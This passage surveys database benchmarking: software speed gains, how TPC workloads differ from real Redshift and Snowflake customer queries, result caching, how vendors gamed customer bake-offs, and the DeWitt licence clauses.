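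Running old and new versions on the same machine isolates the effect of software more cleanly. 2ndQuadrant's *TPC-H performance since PostgreSQL 8.3* did this for every major version of PostgreSQL, a free database, from 8.3, released in 2008, to 13. With 75 gigabytes of data and one processor core per query, the total query time, excluding Query 2, fell from about 2.7 hours to 1.2. Letting the newer versions use several cores per query roughly doubled the speed again. The combined gain was about fourfold in twelve years, whereas growth of 41% a year would have produced a gain of about sixtyfold.

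PostgreSQL is only one product, and it stores its tables by row, so it missed the gains from column storage. PGConf.EU's *Performance Archaeology* (2024) found PostgreSQL's analytical speed mostly unchanged since version 11 and concluded that significant further gains would need fundamental changes, such as column storage.

Query 2 was left out because it became much slower in version 9.3, when the developers made the optimiser smarter. The database could not estimate one of the query's conditions well, and with more plans to choose from, it picked a bad one. Older versions had picked good plans partly by luck. A customer whose main report resembled Query 2 would have seen it slow down after the upgrade, even though most of the other queries got faster.

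For transactions, the evidence is weaker. In *Transaction Performance vs. Moore's Law*, Poess and Nambiar (2010) divided TPC-C scores by the number of processors and found that from 1993 to 2010 the average followed Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They argue that better chips alone don't explain this growth, because a faster processor doesn't help if the rest of the system can't keep up. Vendors went from 12 disks per processor to more than 100, and database engineers had to handle far more simultaneous users competing for the same locks.

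Gray (2005), in *A "Measure of Transaction Processing" 20 Years Later*, divided SQL Server's TPC-C scores by the processors' clock speed. The ratio climbed steeply for about three years, which he called a learning curve, then declined slowly from 1998. It recovered in 2003 and 2004, when larger caches and 64-bit addressing gave the database more memory. Software improvement is easiest to see in the early climb, but Microsoft was also learning how to run the test during those years, so the climb doesn't separate two of Shanley's causes. The later decline doesn't prove that the software stopped improving, because memory was speeding up more slowly than processors.

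### The neglect of complex queries

Work on TPC-A took engineers away from other work. DeWitt and Levine argue that the mainstream vendors neglected complex decision support queries because they focused almost entirely on the two bank tests for ten years. Vendors improved how databases stored data and carried out queries, but improvements in query optimisation were "essentially non-existent". Teradata, which specialised in decision support, came to dominate the market for very large data warehouses.

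DeWitt had a stake in the question, because his Wisconsin benchmark, which tested joins and other building blocks of complex queries, had lost out to Gray's. In 2009 he told Monash that this loss had sent the industry down the wrong path. But Levine, who had spent years working on the transaction tests, signed the same criticism. Monash wasn't sure the loss had such a direct effect, but he agreed about the outcome. He thought the mainstream databases met almost all users' needs for transactions by the early 2000s, while their analytical performance still needed a great deal of improvement in 2008.

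That date is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the argument, that vendors neglected complex queries only because nobody was scoring them. The TPC had offered a decision support test since 1995, thirteen years earlier, and the gap should have begun to close then. Part of the explanation may be that vendors found quicker ways to raise their TPC-D scores, above all by storing the answers in advance. They also had a commercial reason to concentrate on transactions, since banks, airlines and shops were buying systems for that work. TPC-A probably reinforced a preference that the market had already created, but its effect can't be measured without a comparable industry that had no such benchmark.

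### Telling useful tuning from gaming

A vendor's motive for adding a feature is a poor guide to whether it helps customers. IBM funded its new logger to beat Oracle, and customers got a faster logger. The TPC's ban on benchmark specials allows for this by exempting features with real uses. Whether competitors copy a feature is better evidence of its usefulness, but not conclusive, since they may want it for the same benchmark.

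A feature is better evidence of improvement if it works without anyone switching it on. Boncz and colleagues give an example from TPC-H. Query 5 covers one of only five regions, so when more than 20 simulated users run it, many of their queries are identical, and a database that saves its answers can skip the repeats. They understand the rules to let a vendor benefit from such a cache only if it is part of the system's default behaviour and needs no special settings. Ordinary customers then get the cache too, along with any drawbacks.

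The rules also permit some choices that customers would not accept. TPC-H lets vendors store prices as floating-point numbers, which introduces small rounding errors. Boncz and colleagues thought business users would be unlikely to tolerate that. A vendor with a cluster can also copy three of the tables to every machine without having to update the copies, because the test never changes those tables. A real company would have to update every copy whenever it added a supplier or changed its parts list.

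Gray's sorting contests, which grew out of the sort test in his 1985 paper, dealt with the problem by putting commercial sorting programs in one category, Daytona, and benchmark specials in another, Indy. The difference between the winning scores shows roughly how much speed comes from building only for the test. The TPC banned benchmark specials, so its results don't allow a similar comparison.

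The most direct evidence would come from running a customer's own queries on the same machine before and after a vendor's tuning, and comparing the speedup with that on the benchmark. If TPC-H became three times as fast and the customer's work only 5% faster, most of the tuning was for the test. The PostgreSQL measurements come close, but they used the benchmark's queries both times. Choke points offer a partial substitute, because researchers can count how often the same difficulties turn up in customers' queries. Snowflake now promotes its own TPC-H times, saying that the 22 queries mirror common problems in real analytical work, and researchers can check that claim against logs from cloud databases.

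## How do the TPC workloads differ from what customers run?

The TPC's analytical tests resemble customers' longer queries fairly well, but they leave out much of the other work that customers' databases do, such as constantly loading new data, handling huge numbers of tiny requests, and rerunning the same queries every few minutes. Most of the evidence comes from cloud companies, which run their customers' databases and can measure this activity.

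### Early comparisons

Before the cloud, researchers had to ask companies for recordings of their database activity. Hsu, Smith and Young published the first major comparison in 2001, using recordings from ten of the world's largest corporations at their busiest times. The ten workloads differed widely, and on most measures TPC-C and TPC-D fell within their range. For example, the benchmarks and the corporate systems all read or wrote between half a bit and one bit of data per processor instruction.

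The exceptions mostly concerned techniques for coping with slow disks. With prefetching, the database detects that a program is reading a table in order and fetches the next blocks in advance. TPC-C does very little reading in order, so excellent prefetching barely improves a vendor's score. Write buffering, which holds changes in memory and sends them to disk later, also helped less on the benchmarks than on the corporate systems. The tests also made different demands on locking and scheduling.

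Kavalanekar, Narayanan and colleagues at Microsoft recorded every disk operation on servers for four of the company's services (instant messaging, e-mail, a web portal, and a photo and video store) and did the same for TPC-C, TPC-E and TPC-H (*DBMS workloads in online services*, 2009). Even at peak times, three of the services made far fewer disk requests per gigabyte of data than the benchmarks did, but the instant-messaging database had a peak rate close to TPC-C's. Demand on the services also rose and fell with the time of day and sometimes jumped suddenly, whereas the TPC tests have no daily cycle.

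Kavalanekar and colleagues traced only one server per service, in one case for 25 minutes, and measured only the disks. But the services differed so much from each other that the team thought each would need its own benchmark.

### What Redshift customers run

In *Why TPC Is Not Enough*, van Renen, Horn and colleagues (2024) analysed a month of records from customers of Redshift, an analytical database that Amazon rents out. The records came from the customers' clusters, which are groups of machines that work as one database. Most of the team worked for Amazon. Privacy rules kept them from reading the customers' queries or data, so they used anonymised statistics such as running times and numbers of joins. For comparison, they ran TPC-H and TPC-DS on a ten-node Redshift cluster with 3 terabytes of data, including the benchmarks' data updates, which most people leave out.

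The table shows how the total running time divides among different kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Redshift customers | TPC-H | TPC-DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only queries | 28.6% | 91.6% | 86.7% |
| Loading data from files | 38.3% | 1.1% | 10.8% |
| Saving a query's result as a new table | 16.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Inserting, updating and deleting rows | 12.1% | 7.4% | 2.5% |
| Maintenance and other work | 4.6% | 0% | 0% |

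Redshift customers spent two-thirds of their machine time changing data. If a vendor made read-only queries twice as fast and improved nothing else, total time would fall by 46% on TPC-H but by only 14% for Redshift's customers.

The queries also varied much more in length:

| Running time of the query | Share of Redshift queries | Share of Redshift running time | Share of TPC-H running time | Share of TPC-DS running time |
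|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 seconds | 62.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 to 1 second | 24.9% | 2.3% | 0% | 2% |
| 1 to 10 seconds | 9.9% | 7.3% | 3% | 19% |
| 10 to 60 seconds | 2.2% | 13.3% | 30% | 25% |
| 1 to 10 minutes | 0.9% | 35.7% | 66% | 55% |
| Over 10 minutes | 0.1% | 41.1% | 0% | 0% |

About 62% of customers' queries finished within a tenth of a second, and none of the benchmark queries did. The benchmark result depends partly on the set-up, since those queries would have run faster on a smaller database or a bigger cluster. It is harder to attribute the benchmarks' narrow range of run times to the set-up. A Redshift cluster may have to refresh a dashboard in a fraction of a second while a job that started hours ago is still running, so Redshift's scheduler lets short queries go ahead of long ones. Van Renen and colleagues point out that engineers would have had no reason to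 build this feature if they had looked only at TPC-H and TPC-DS.

The match is much better for longer queries. Redshift queries that took between one second and a minute scanned 4.15 tables on average, compared with 4.00 for TPC-H queries. Redshift queries that took over a minute had 2.19 hash joins, the usual way of combining large tables, compared with 2.54 in TPC-H. TPC-DS queries have 5.46, more than most customers need even for long queries. This resemblance matters a lot because queries of more than a second were only 13% of the total but used 97% of the running time. Van Renen and colleagues still want a test like the TPC's for the part of the database that runs queries, with separate tests for loading, scaling and the rest.

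They also describe the filters in customers' queries as "not terribly different" from those in the benchmarks. This slightly understates the difference for TPC-H, where 51% of table scans have no filter, compared with 21% on Redshift.

Customers' data is messier than the TPC's. More than half of the columns on Redshift hold variable-length text, compared with 21% in TPC-H and 11% in TPC-DS. TPC-H has no missing values, and it spreads its values so evenly that an optimiser can safely treat each one as about equally common. In real tables, a few values often account for a large share of the rows. An optimiser that treats all values as equally common can then badly misestimate how many rows a query will return and choose a slow plan.

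### What reporting tools ask Snowflake

In *Workload Insights From The Snowflake Data Cloud* (2025), Szlang, Bress and colleagues could examine the SQL itself. They studied 667 million queries sent to Snowflake from one region by reporting tools, which let analysts build charts and dashboards without writing SQL by hand. (The abstract gives the period as two weeks, but the description of the method gives 21 to 27 October 2024.) They excluded jobs that load and prepare data, which explains why reads outnumbered writes by 25 to 1 in their sample, whereas Redshift's customers spent most of their machine time on writes.

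Of the statements, 31% only looked up which tables, views or other objects the database contained, so that the tool could show them to its user. TPC-DS has no such statements. Of the queries that sorted their results and limited the number of rows returned, 60% set the limit to zero, apparently because the tool only needed a description of the columns.

The team compared the queries with TPC-DS on many other measures, including these:

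| Measure | Snowflake queries | TPC-DS |
|---|---|---|
| Join keys that are text | 46% | 17% |
| Filtered columns that are text | 58% | 22% |
| Joins that are outer joins | 37% | 3% |
| Filters that remove at least 80% of rows | 59% | 86% |
| Joins that leave the number of rows about the same | 70% | 72% |
| Aggregations with one to five grouping columns | 79% | 84% |

An outer join keeps rows that have no match in the other table. A sales manager might use one to list all customers, including those who bought nothing this year. Text keys matter because computers usually compare whole numbers faster than text. A vendor who tuned joins only for TPC-DS would focus mainly on whole-number keys and could neglect nearly half of the keys that Snowflake's customers use.

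Real queries can also be far longer and more complicated than those in TPC-DS. About 21% of the Snowflake statements were longer than 10 kilobytes, counting the definitions of any views they used. A few queries had over a thousand joins, whereas TPC-DS queries rarely have more than ten. Yet 34% of the Snowflake queries with joins had only one or two, compared with 9% in TPC-DS.

Even so, Szlang and colleagues think TPC-DS captures the core of this kind of work and would rather extend it than replace it. All of them worked for Snowflake, which advertises its speed on real workloads and so benefits when standard tests look unrealistic. Snowflake has not released the queries, citing customer privacy, so outsiders can't check the figures. Amazon did publish a dataset, Redset, with statistics on individual queries from 400 Redshift clusters over three months.

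### How often queries repeat

When the TPC split TPC-D in 1999, nobody could tell its members what proportion of customers' queries were repeats. Van Renen and colleagues later measured this on Redshift. They counted a query as a repeat only if its text exactly matched an earlier one, ignoring spaces and comments, so the same question about a different month would count as a new query. If a customer sends one query three times, another twice and three others once each, three of the eight are repeats, a rate of 37.5%.

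In half of the clusters, 80% of queries were exact repeats. For more than half of the repeating queries, the next repeat typically came in under 100 seconds, about what one would expect from a dashboard that refreshes itself. Queries that ran for more than an hour also nearly always repeated, so trivial requests alone don't explain the high rate. By contrast, van Renen and colleagues found no exact repeats in a single run of TPC-H or TPC-DS. TPC-H had to run between 10 and 100 times in a row before half of its filters were repeats.

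A result cache exploits repetition by reusing a saved answer as long as the tables have not changed. Redshift's cache answers only about 20% of queries. Another 20% or so are new, so no cache could answer them. Most of the remaining misses are repeats whose answers the database did not save the last time. In 30% of these cases, another transaction was changing one of the tables. In 24%, the query belonged to a transaction that also wrote data, and in a further 24% it used a function such as `CURRENT_DATE`, whose value can change between runs of the same query.

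Redshift customers also store answers themselves, spending 16.4% of their running time on statements that save a query's result as a new table. About a third of these tables were created more than once within a week, and in 95% of those cases the customer used the new copy exactly as they had used the old one. About 80% of the saved tables were each read by only one query. Van Renen and colleagues infer that customers often create these tables to compute answers in advance, much as a materialised view does.

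### Why caching looks useless on standard tests

Redset contains no SQL and no customer data, so nobody can replay it directly. Redbench, a set of tests from German universities, uses it as a pattern for new workloads. The first version (Krid, Stoian and Kipf, 2025) has 30 workloads, three for each of ten levels of repetition, so a vendor can see how a feature works for customers who repeat nearly all their queries and for those who repeat almost none. This version left out writes and any query that Redshift had answered from its result cache, which made it a poor test of result caching.

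A later version, by Wehrstein, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), also called *Redbench*, added the writes. One of its two methods works like this:

1. The program reads the record of each query in Redset. This gives the time, the tables involved, the number of joins, the amount of data read and a code that is the same for identical queries.
2. It matches the customer's tables to those of IMDb, a public database of films, pairing the most heavily read tables with the largest ones.
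3. It writes a new SQL query that joins a similar set of tables and reads a similar share of the data.
4. When a code comes up again, the program sends the same SQL again. When the customer changed a table, the program changes the corresponding film table at the same point in the sequence.

The other method takes queries from existing benchmarks and puts them in the customer's order. Because it has fewer queries to choose from, it repeats them more often than the customer did. As a baseline, the team also ran benchmark queries in a fixed rotation, with a write after every few reads. They imitated one Redshift customer's database, which had handled about 25,000 reads and 11,000 writes in May 2024, and measured how much result caching sped up four commercial cloud databases:

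| Workload | Exact repeats | Repeats with no relevant write in between | Speedup from result caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's own queries | 73% | 72% | Not measured |
| Newly written queries | 79% | 73% | 1.10 to 2.00 times |
| Benchmark queries in the customer's order | 98% | 97% | 2.12 to 2.98 times |
| Benchmark queries in rotation | 74% | 0% | At most 1.08 times |

The rotation repeats its queries about as often as the customer did, but its repeats come too late for result caching to help. It runs thousands of other statements before it returns to a query, and by then a write has always changed one of the query's tables, which makes the saved answer invalid. The customer's repeats nearly always came before any such change. An engineer who saw only the last row would conclude that result caching wasn't worth building.

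The comparison is weaker evidence against the TPC than it looks. The rotation used two research benchmarks built on the film data, neither of them from the TPC. Wehrstein and colleagues also added the writes, so their setup caused some of the poor result. With TPC-H and TPC-DS, a cache can't help much when a run has no repeats, and it has no effect when someone repeats a run with the cache switched off, as Snowflake advises.

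The speedups in the middle rows are probably too optimistic for a typical customer. They come from imitating one customer's database, where 72% of reads were repeats that a cache could in principle have answered. Redshift's actual cache answers about 20% of queries. Functions such as `CURRENT_DATE` account for some of that gap, and Redbench isn't designed to reproduce them.

Unrealistic tests can also hide a feature's overhead. One of the four databases can store which rows satisfied a condition, such as a date after 1 May, and use this to skip data in later queries. This cut the running time by 35% with the benchmark queries in the customer's order, but made the whole job slower with the newly written queries, which come closer to what the customer did. The team thinks the database was spending more time checking and discarding the stored results after each write than it saved on the reads.

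### Are stored answers a cheat?

These measurements weaken one of the main objections to Oracle's and IBM's TPC-D results, that stored answers are little help because analysts mostly ask new questions. On Redshift, at least, most queries are not new. A database that prepares answers to frequent queries is doing what its customers would otherwise do by hand, and TPC-H, which forbids stored answers, gives it no credit for this. Redshift can create materialised views automatically by watching for repetition. Van Renen and colleagues say that such features help customers much more than they help a TPC score, so the fastest system on the TPC tests may not be the fastest for customers. (They have an interest in saying so, because Amazon sells these features.)

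The Redshift figures don't justify the TPC-D scores. Redshift's customers in the 2020s differ from the companies that bought databases in 1999, when fewer programs refreshed dashboards around the clock. TPC-D was also presented as a test of ad hoc queries, and its power score barely reflected the work of keeping stored answers up to date, which is substantial for customers whose data changes all day.

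Whether storing answers is a trick therefore depends on the test. If a benchmark repeats queries and changes the data as often as customers do, and counts the time for both queries and updates, a vendor who stores answers gets roughly the credit the technique deserves. The vendor gets far too much credit if the test times a few queries known in advance and the results are reported as if the queries were new. A test that forbids stored answers gives the vendor too little credit, although it is still useful for measuring how fast a database computes an answer from scratch.

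### The queries customers never send

In their 2026 conference paper *Survivorship Bias in Industrial Database Workloads*, Marcus, Tao and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania object to all research based on customers' logs. They argue that users learn what a database does well and, if a query is too slow, rewrite it, get the information elsewhere or do without. The logs then contain only the queries that survived. Engineers study the logs and speed up whatever is common, which encourages customers to send even more of it. A high rate of repetition might therefore arise partly because databases handle new questions badly.

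Redshift translates each new query into machine code before running it and keeps the translation, so an identical query later starts without that delay. Customers who notice this have a reason to reuse earlier queries rather than write new ones.

The ideal experiment would have been for a vendor to slow down new queries and see whether its customers stopped sending them. No vendor was willing, so Marcus and colleagues compared eight existing products. They don't name the products, citing the DeWitt clauses in vendors' licences. For each one, they plotted the delay before a new query starts against the percentage of queries that repeat within a week. The repetition rates ranged from 58% to 75% and tended to be higher for products with longer delays. Statistically, the delay accounted for 64% of the variation in these rates, and a relationship this strong would arise by chance about 1.7% of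 the time.

Eight products make a very small sample, and the group used those it could get data for. The figures came from a mix of published research, private messages and the group's own tests. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A company that mostly runs fixed reports may choose a database with slow start-up because the delay hardly affects it, in which case the database hasn't changed the company's habits.

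The other test came about by chance in the 2010s, when a summer intern at a database vendor greatly sped up rollup queries, which calculate totals at several levels at once, such as by year, by month and by day. Only about 2% of customers had been using them, so an engineer looking for common queries to improve would have ignored them. In the 16 weeks after the release, the share rose to about 6%. Some customers may have learned about rollups from the release notes, and the result concerns one feature of one product, but it does show that low use in the logs doesn't prove low demand.

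The objection does little to weaken the case for caching, because 58% of queries were repeats even on the product with the least repetition. Even if slow start-up explained the whole difference among the eight products, that difference is only 17 percentage points. The objection matters more when engineers decide what to neglect. Speeding up new queries is an obvious priority when they make up 42% of the total, but at 25% an engineer might accept making them slower in exchange for faster repeats, which would give customers even less reason to ask anything new.

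Invented tests can also expose weaknesses that don't appear in logs. In slides for the talk *Survivorship bias? in my database workload?* (2026), Marcus and colleagues imagine a cloud company in a world where nobody had invented column stores. Its logs would contain few large analytical queries because those would be too slow to bother with, and its engineers might conclude that customers didn't want them. A benchmark full of such queries would at least have shown how badly the product handled them. The group still considers real logs a major improvement on guessing what customers do.

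## How did customers test databases for themselves, and how were those tests gamed?

A company can avoid the mismatch between the TPC's workloads and its own by testing databases on its own data. Vendors often call such a bake-off a proof of concept. It has no certified auditor and no public report, so its reliability depends heavily on how well the customer designs and supervises it. Vendors found many ways to game these tests that an inexperienced buyer could miss, and buyers ruined some tests through their own mistakes.

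### How a bake-off runs

Customers were testing computers themselves before the TPC existed. The bank whose request for bids led to DebitCredit set its own speed target in 1973. Customer-run tests were the US government's most common way of comparing computers by 1982, according to GAO's *Benchmarking* (1982), a report by Congress's auditors. By 2008, almost every company buying a new brand of analytical database ran such tests, according to Curt Monash's *Interpreting the results of data warehouse proofs-of-concept (POCs)* (DBMS2, 2008).

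A typical trial of analytical databases goes like this:

1. The customer makes a shortlist of a few products.
2. It copies some tables from its working database, disguises the personal details and gives each vendor the files and a set of queries.
3. The vendors' engineers load the data, rewrite any queries that their product can't run and tune the system.
4. The customer or the vendor runs the queries, first one at a time and then many at once, and records how long they take.
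5. The customer weighs the times against the prices and the work involved, and picks a winner.

Customers test databases themselves mainly because published scores are so hard to match. DeWitt and Levine write that customers "essentially never" reproduce vendors' results. They also quote Gray's 1991 remark that a salesperson's figures are really "a guarantee that the product will never exceed the quoted performance".

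### Monash's case for trials

Besides objecting to the unrealistic hardware in TPC-H results such as ParAccel's, Monash argued on DBMS2 that vendors tuned heavily for the test. He also argued that analytical databases perform so differently on different workloads that a TPC-H score is a poor guide to performance on any other workload. He advised buyers to consider ParAccel's product only after a trial in which the company could not tune extensively off site, and he felt much the same about its competitors. Richard Gostanian, who had worked on the ParAccel result, replied that many customers did use TPC-H results to make their shortlists. This more modest use is reasonable, since a score at least shows that a product can run the 22 TPC-H queries on the amount of data tested.

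Monash had commercial interests in database testing. He advised many competing vendors and sold consulting to buyers, and in about 1996 he had advised Sybase on how to counter its poor benchmark results in its marketing. He wrote his main guide to trials, DBMS2's *Best practices for analytic DBMS POCs*, at the request of Netezza, a database company and client of his, and said so in the post.

The guide recommends treating a trial as a test of the hypothesis that a particular product, on a given number of machines and with a given amount of staff time, can run the company's workload with consistently satisfactory response times. The workload should include the busiest periods, data loading, backups and partial failures. Monash warned buyers not to focus on a single number, or on the speedup of their worst query, the "Query from Hell".

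A trial from 2008 illustrates the problem with single numbers. One of Monash's clients had beaten a customer's existing database on all 16 reports tested, by factors ranging from 1.8 to 335.5. The overall speedup depended on how one calculated it:

| Method | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Mean of the 16 speedups | 62 times |
| Geometric mean of the 16 speedups | 19 times |
| Median of the 16 speedups | 17 times |
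| Reduction in total running time | 12 times |

The vendor chose 62, of which 21 came from the single report with the 335.5-fold speedup. Monash preferred 12, the factor by which the total time would fall if the customer ran each report equally often. Even that figure may overstate the new database's advantage, because Monash believed the old times came from the customer's production system. The new database may therefore have had newer hardware as well as help from its vendor's engineers.

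### How vendors won

The most complete list of tricks is in *The Masked Analyst Reveals Benchmark’s Biggest Tricks and Cheats* (Ebel, 2021). Douglas Ebel trained benchmark staff at Teradata, which published the paper, and had spent more than a decade running customer trials or helping others run them. He doesn't name the vendors he accuses, so outsiders can't check his cases. Teradata also competed with many of the companies that might have been involved.

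One trick is to reuse saved results. A company that sold reporting software ran a test of 106 queries after a "warm-up" run that filled the result cache. Ebel's team repeated the test on Amazon's Redshift. The queries took 125.33 seconds with the cache off and 7.74 seconds with it on, because the database ran only two of them again. Real users repeat queries too, as the company argued, but the cache answered 98% of the queries in this test, compared with about 20% for Redshift's customers.

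Vendors also moved work to a time when nobody was measuring. One had to load 23.8 terabytes of data into 227 tables, and asked the customer to split the data into small files first. The customer produced more than 80,000 of them. The load then took less than a day, which impressed the customer, but this figure left out the time spent splitting the files. (Ebel gives the size of the pieces as 10 gigabytes, which would make only about 2,400 files, so one of his numbers must be wrong.)

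Sorting the data before loading it works in a similar way. Some databases store the lowest and highest values in each block of a table. If a sales table is in date order, a query about 1 May can skip nearly every block, but if the dates are scattered, almost any block might contain that day, and the database has to read them all. Ebel doesn't object to the feature, but he wants customers to count the sorting as preparation time. He also points out that in ordinary use new rows keep arriving, so the data doesn't stay as well sorted as it was in the test.

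When a test has few queries, the vendor's engineers can tune each one by hand. They can add hints, which override the optimiser's choice of plan, or create a materialised view that helps only one slow query. They can also pin tables in memory so that the database never reads them from disk. Customers use these techniques too, but they can't hand-tune hundreds of regular jobs and every new question from thousands of people. Ebel recommends asking for the definition of everything the vendor created and checking how many queries each item helps.

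Some vendors deliberately propose a small test by asking for the customer's five worst queries. Ebel (2021) objects in *Benchmark Deception* that success proves only that 0.1% of the workload will run faster. This understates how much the worst queries matter, since the longest 0.1% of queries on Redshift use 41% of the running time. Still, five hand-tuned queries are a poor guide to how the other long queries will run, let alone the short ones.

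Oversized hardware is harder to recognise as a trick, because the vendor can argue that a smaller machine will be slower only in proportion to its size. Suppose the test data fills 1 terabyte and the test machine has 1.5 terabytes of memory. If the customer buys a machine half the size, a quarter of the data no longer fits in memory. Queries that need that quarter have to wait for the disks, and the speed falls by more than half. Ebel recommends telling every vendor which machines the others are using so that they can object, much as rivals can after reading the TPC's disclosure reports.

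Vendors may not need tricks if they can influence the design of the test. Bloor Research's *Data warehouse appliances* explains that products built to read disks very fast, such as Netezza's, will always win if the customer runs large queries one at a time. IBM's product relied more on keeping data in memory, so it had a better chance when many simultaneous queries needed the same data. Each vendor therefore recommended the kind of test that suited its own design.

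Ebel's advice has this problem too. He complains that 82% of TPC-H's queries scan at least a year of orders, while 60% to 90% of the queries in the data warehouses he has studied finish within a second. He suggests that rivals avoid testing short queries because they can't handle enough of them, so a test with many short queries presumably suited Teradata. But the Redshift figures support his factual claims.

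### Customers' own mistakes

A customer caused the most extreme distortion Ebel describes. A large mortgage lender planned to run 56 queries in every session, at nine levels of load from 1 to 500 simultaneous sessions. The test with five sessions took an hour, so the full series would have taken several hundred hours for each of three vendors. The lender cut the list to eight queries. Together these used 402,813 seconds of processor time, or about 112 hours, and returned an average of 199 million rows each.

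So many rows would have filled up the server that was simulating the users. To avoid this, the lender put each query inside another one that only counted the rows:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ( original query )`

The database no longer had to produce the rows, and it can often count them without doing most of the original work. Suppose that a chain of shops wants its total revenue:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM (SELECT SUM(amount) FROM sales)`

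A grand total is always a single row, so the answer is always 1, and the database can return it without reading any sales. If the original query asks for a total per shop, the database has to count the shops but doesn't have to add up their sales. With the change, the lender's eight queries used 15 seconds of processor time, about 1/27,000 of what they had used before. The lender could learn almost nothing from the new times about how fast a database would run the original queries.

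The database administrator at an American insurance company submitted 500 simple queries at the same instant, and then 1,000. Each test lasted less than a minute. Ebel's rule of thumb is that a company with 1,000 users has about 100 logged on in a busy period and about 10 queries running, because people spend most of their time reading results, writing queries and getting coffee. By that rule, 1,000 simultaneous queries would require 100,000 users.

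The winner was faster because it spent less time optimising each query. That helps with simple queries, where almost any plan works well, but a bad plan for a complicated query can waste hours. Six months later, the insurer's new system kept crashing under its normal workload. Ebel plausibly blames the test, but his account doesn't establish that poor optimisation caused the crashes.

*Benchmark Deception and How to Avoid It* (Ebel, 2021) describes how an attempt to protect privacy spoiled another insurer's test in 2019. The testers shuffled all the dates at random, so half of the claims had a payment date before the accident, sometimes before the policy began, and many queries became useless.

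Smaller errors can also make a product look faster. A query that fails adds little or nothing to the total time, and one that reads an empty table finishes at once. Customers can catch most of these errors, accidental or not, by comparing row counts with those from the original system.

### Prices fitted to the test

A vendor can also fit its prices to a customer's test. The best evidence concerns remote computing services rather than databases. US government agencies rented these services in the early 1980s. In 1980 the Army chose Boeing Computer Services to run its recruiting system after a benchmark with four competitors. The Army expected to pay $8.5 million over five years. Boeing offered a low flat rate up to a fixed amount of use and ordinary commercial rates above it.

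The benchmark didn't represent the Army's real programs well, and the workload estimates left out overseas recruiting and a planned extension of the system. The Army had expected at most 139 simultaneous users and got 248. By December 1981 it was paying the higher rates for about 87% of its use, and the projected cost had risen to $120 million, although the Army was enlisting fewer recruits than before. GAO's *Teleprocessing Services Contracts for the Support of Army and Navy Recruitment* (1982) also describes a similar Navy contract, whose projected cost rose from $524,000 to $13 million.

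GAO then looked at contracts across the government. GAO's *Contracting For Computer Teleprocessing Services Can Be Improved* (1983) distinguishes contracts with an unrepresentative benchmark from those with unbalanced prices, meaning low prices for the expected amount of work and high ones beyond it:

| Problem | Contracts | Cost above the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative benchmark | 7 | 123% to 388% |
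| Unbalanced prices | 3 | Two within projections; one ended before production began |
| Both | 5 | 615% to 13,468% for the four with data |

All 11 overruns that GAO found in competitive contracts involved an unrepresentative benchmark. Unbalanced prices were extremely expensive when combined with such a benchmark. They did no measurable harm on their own, but only two contracts had unbalanced prices alone.

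### Whose premises?

Vendors have more chances to use Ebel's tricks when they host a trial, so the location became a selling point. Netezza was happy to ship its machines to customers for them to test, and claimed that Oracle never did this with Exadata, its competing product. In DBMS2's *Oracle says they do onsite Exadata POCs after all* (2009), Monash says Oracle ignored his first question about this. When he showed the company a draft article repeating Netezza's claim, Oracle said it had done such trials but couldn't give him an example. He concluded that Oracle was "at best, reluctant".

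Other vendors fell in between. ParAccel generally insisted on running trials itself, though it would do so at the customer's site if pressed. Teradata preferred to run trials on its own premises but said it was doing more than half of them at customers' sites. Vertica, which sold only software, let people download it and try it themselves.

A reader of Monash's post made a good case for vendor sites. Customers have other work to do, and testing three products at once takes floor space, power and networking for equipment that will stay only a few weeks. Shipping the machines is expensive, and some arrive damaged. In the trials this reader knew about, customers watched live performance figures and ran some tests by hand. (All of the Netezza trials among them had taken place at Netezza.)

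Monash accepted that a trial at a vendor's site could be respectable. But he thought customers learned more at their own site, where they could see how much work the results took and try things when the vendor's staff weren't around. Another reader thought the important question was who did the work. Monash agreed that customers were better off running the test themselves at the vendor's site than letting the vendor run it at the customer's site.

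The US government had long had safeguards for trials run at a vendor's site. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Benchmarking ADP Systems in the Competitive Procurement Environment* (1977) told agencies to send a small team, inspect the hardware and get a certified list of the software. Vendors received the programs and sample data in advance but could not optimise the code by hand. After arriving, the team changed some of the data before the timed run. The changes kept the amount of work the same but altered the answers, so a vendor who had stored the original answers would return wrong ones.

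### The DeWitt clause

Other buyers rarely learn how a bake-off turned out. One reason is the DeWitt clause, the vendors' ban on publishing test results without permission. It was a response to David DeWitt's Wisconsin benchmark, which compared several named products in the early 1980s and showed that Oracle's was very slow. DeWitt told Dyck (2002), in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, that Oracle's Larry Ellison had called the department head and said, "You have to fire this guy." The university refused, and vendors soon began adding the clause.

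DeWitt writes in *The Wisconsin Benchmark* that the benchmark was effective because it named the products. Vendors had to respond, and the large differences in speed that the test had found in 1983 gradually disappeared. DeWitt's group was more cautious with its next two benchmarks, publishing results for only one system in each, and vendors ignored them. The DeWitt clause has a similar effect on other researchers. Olsson and Xin (2021) point out in *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* that these researchers often have to call a product "DBMS-X".

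The usual defence of the clause is that benchmarking is difficult and that outsiders who get it wrong will mislead customers. Mark Callaghan, a database engineer, agreed about the difficulty in Small Datum's *DeWitt Clause vs the public cloud* (2021) but thought the argument was made in bad faith, given how vendors had run their own benchmarks. His survey of licence terms, with some later changes, gives this picture:

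| Vendor | Terms on benchmarks | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle (cloud) | Approval needed to publish results, or even to run a test | June 2020 |
| Google | Approval needed to publish; competitors may not test at all | October 2021 |
| Microsoft (SQL Server) | Written approval needed to publish | Undated |
| Amazon | Publication allowed on reciprocal terms | October 2021 |
| Databricks | Clause dropped, reciprocal terms added | November 2021 |
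| Snowflake | No clause | November 2021 |
| MongoDB Atlas, CockroachDB | No clause | 2021 |
| SingleStore, PlanetScale | Clause dropped, reciprocal terms added | Undated |

The SQL Server wording comes from Brent Ozar's *The DeWitt Clause*. DeWitt later worked for Microsoft. Under reciprocal terms, a competitor who publishes a test of the vendor's product must let the vendor publish tests of the competitor's product. SingleStore said in *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Greater Transparency in Benchmarking* that it had never enforced its old clause. PlanetScale's new terms also address the worry about bad tests by requiring anyone who publishes a result to include everything needed to repeat it (quoted in Dicken, *Transparency in benchmarking*).

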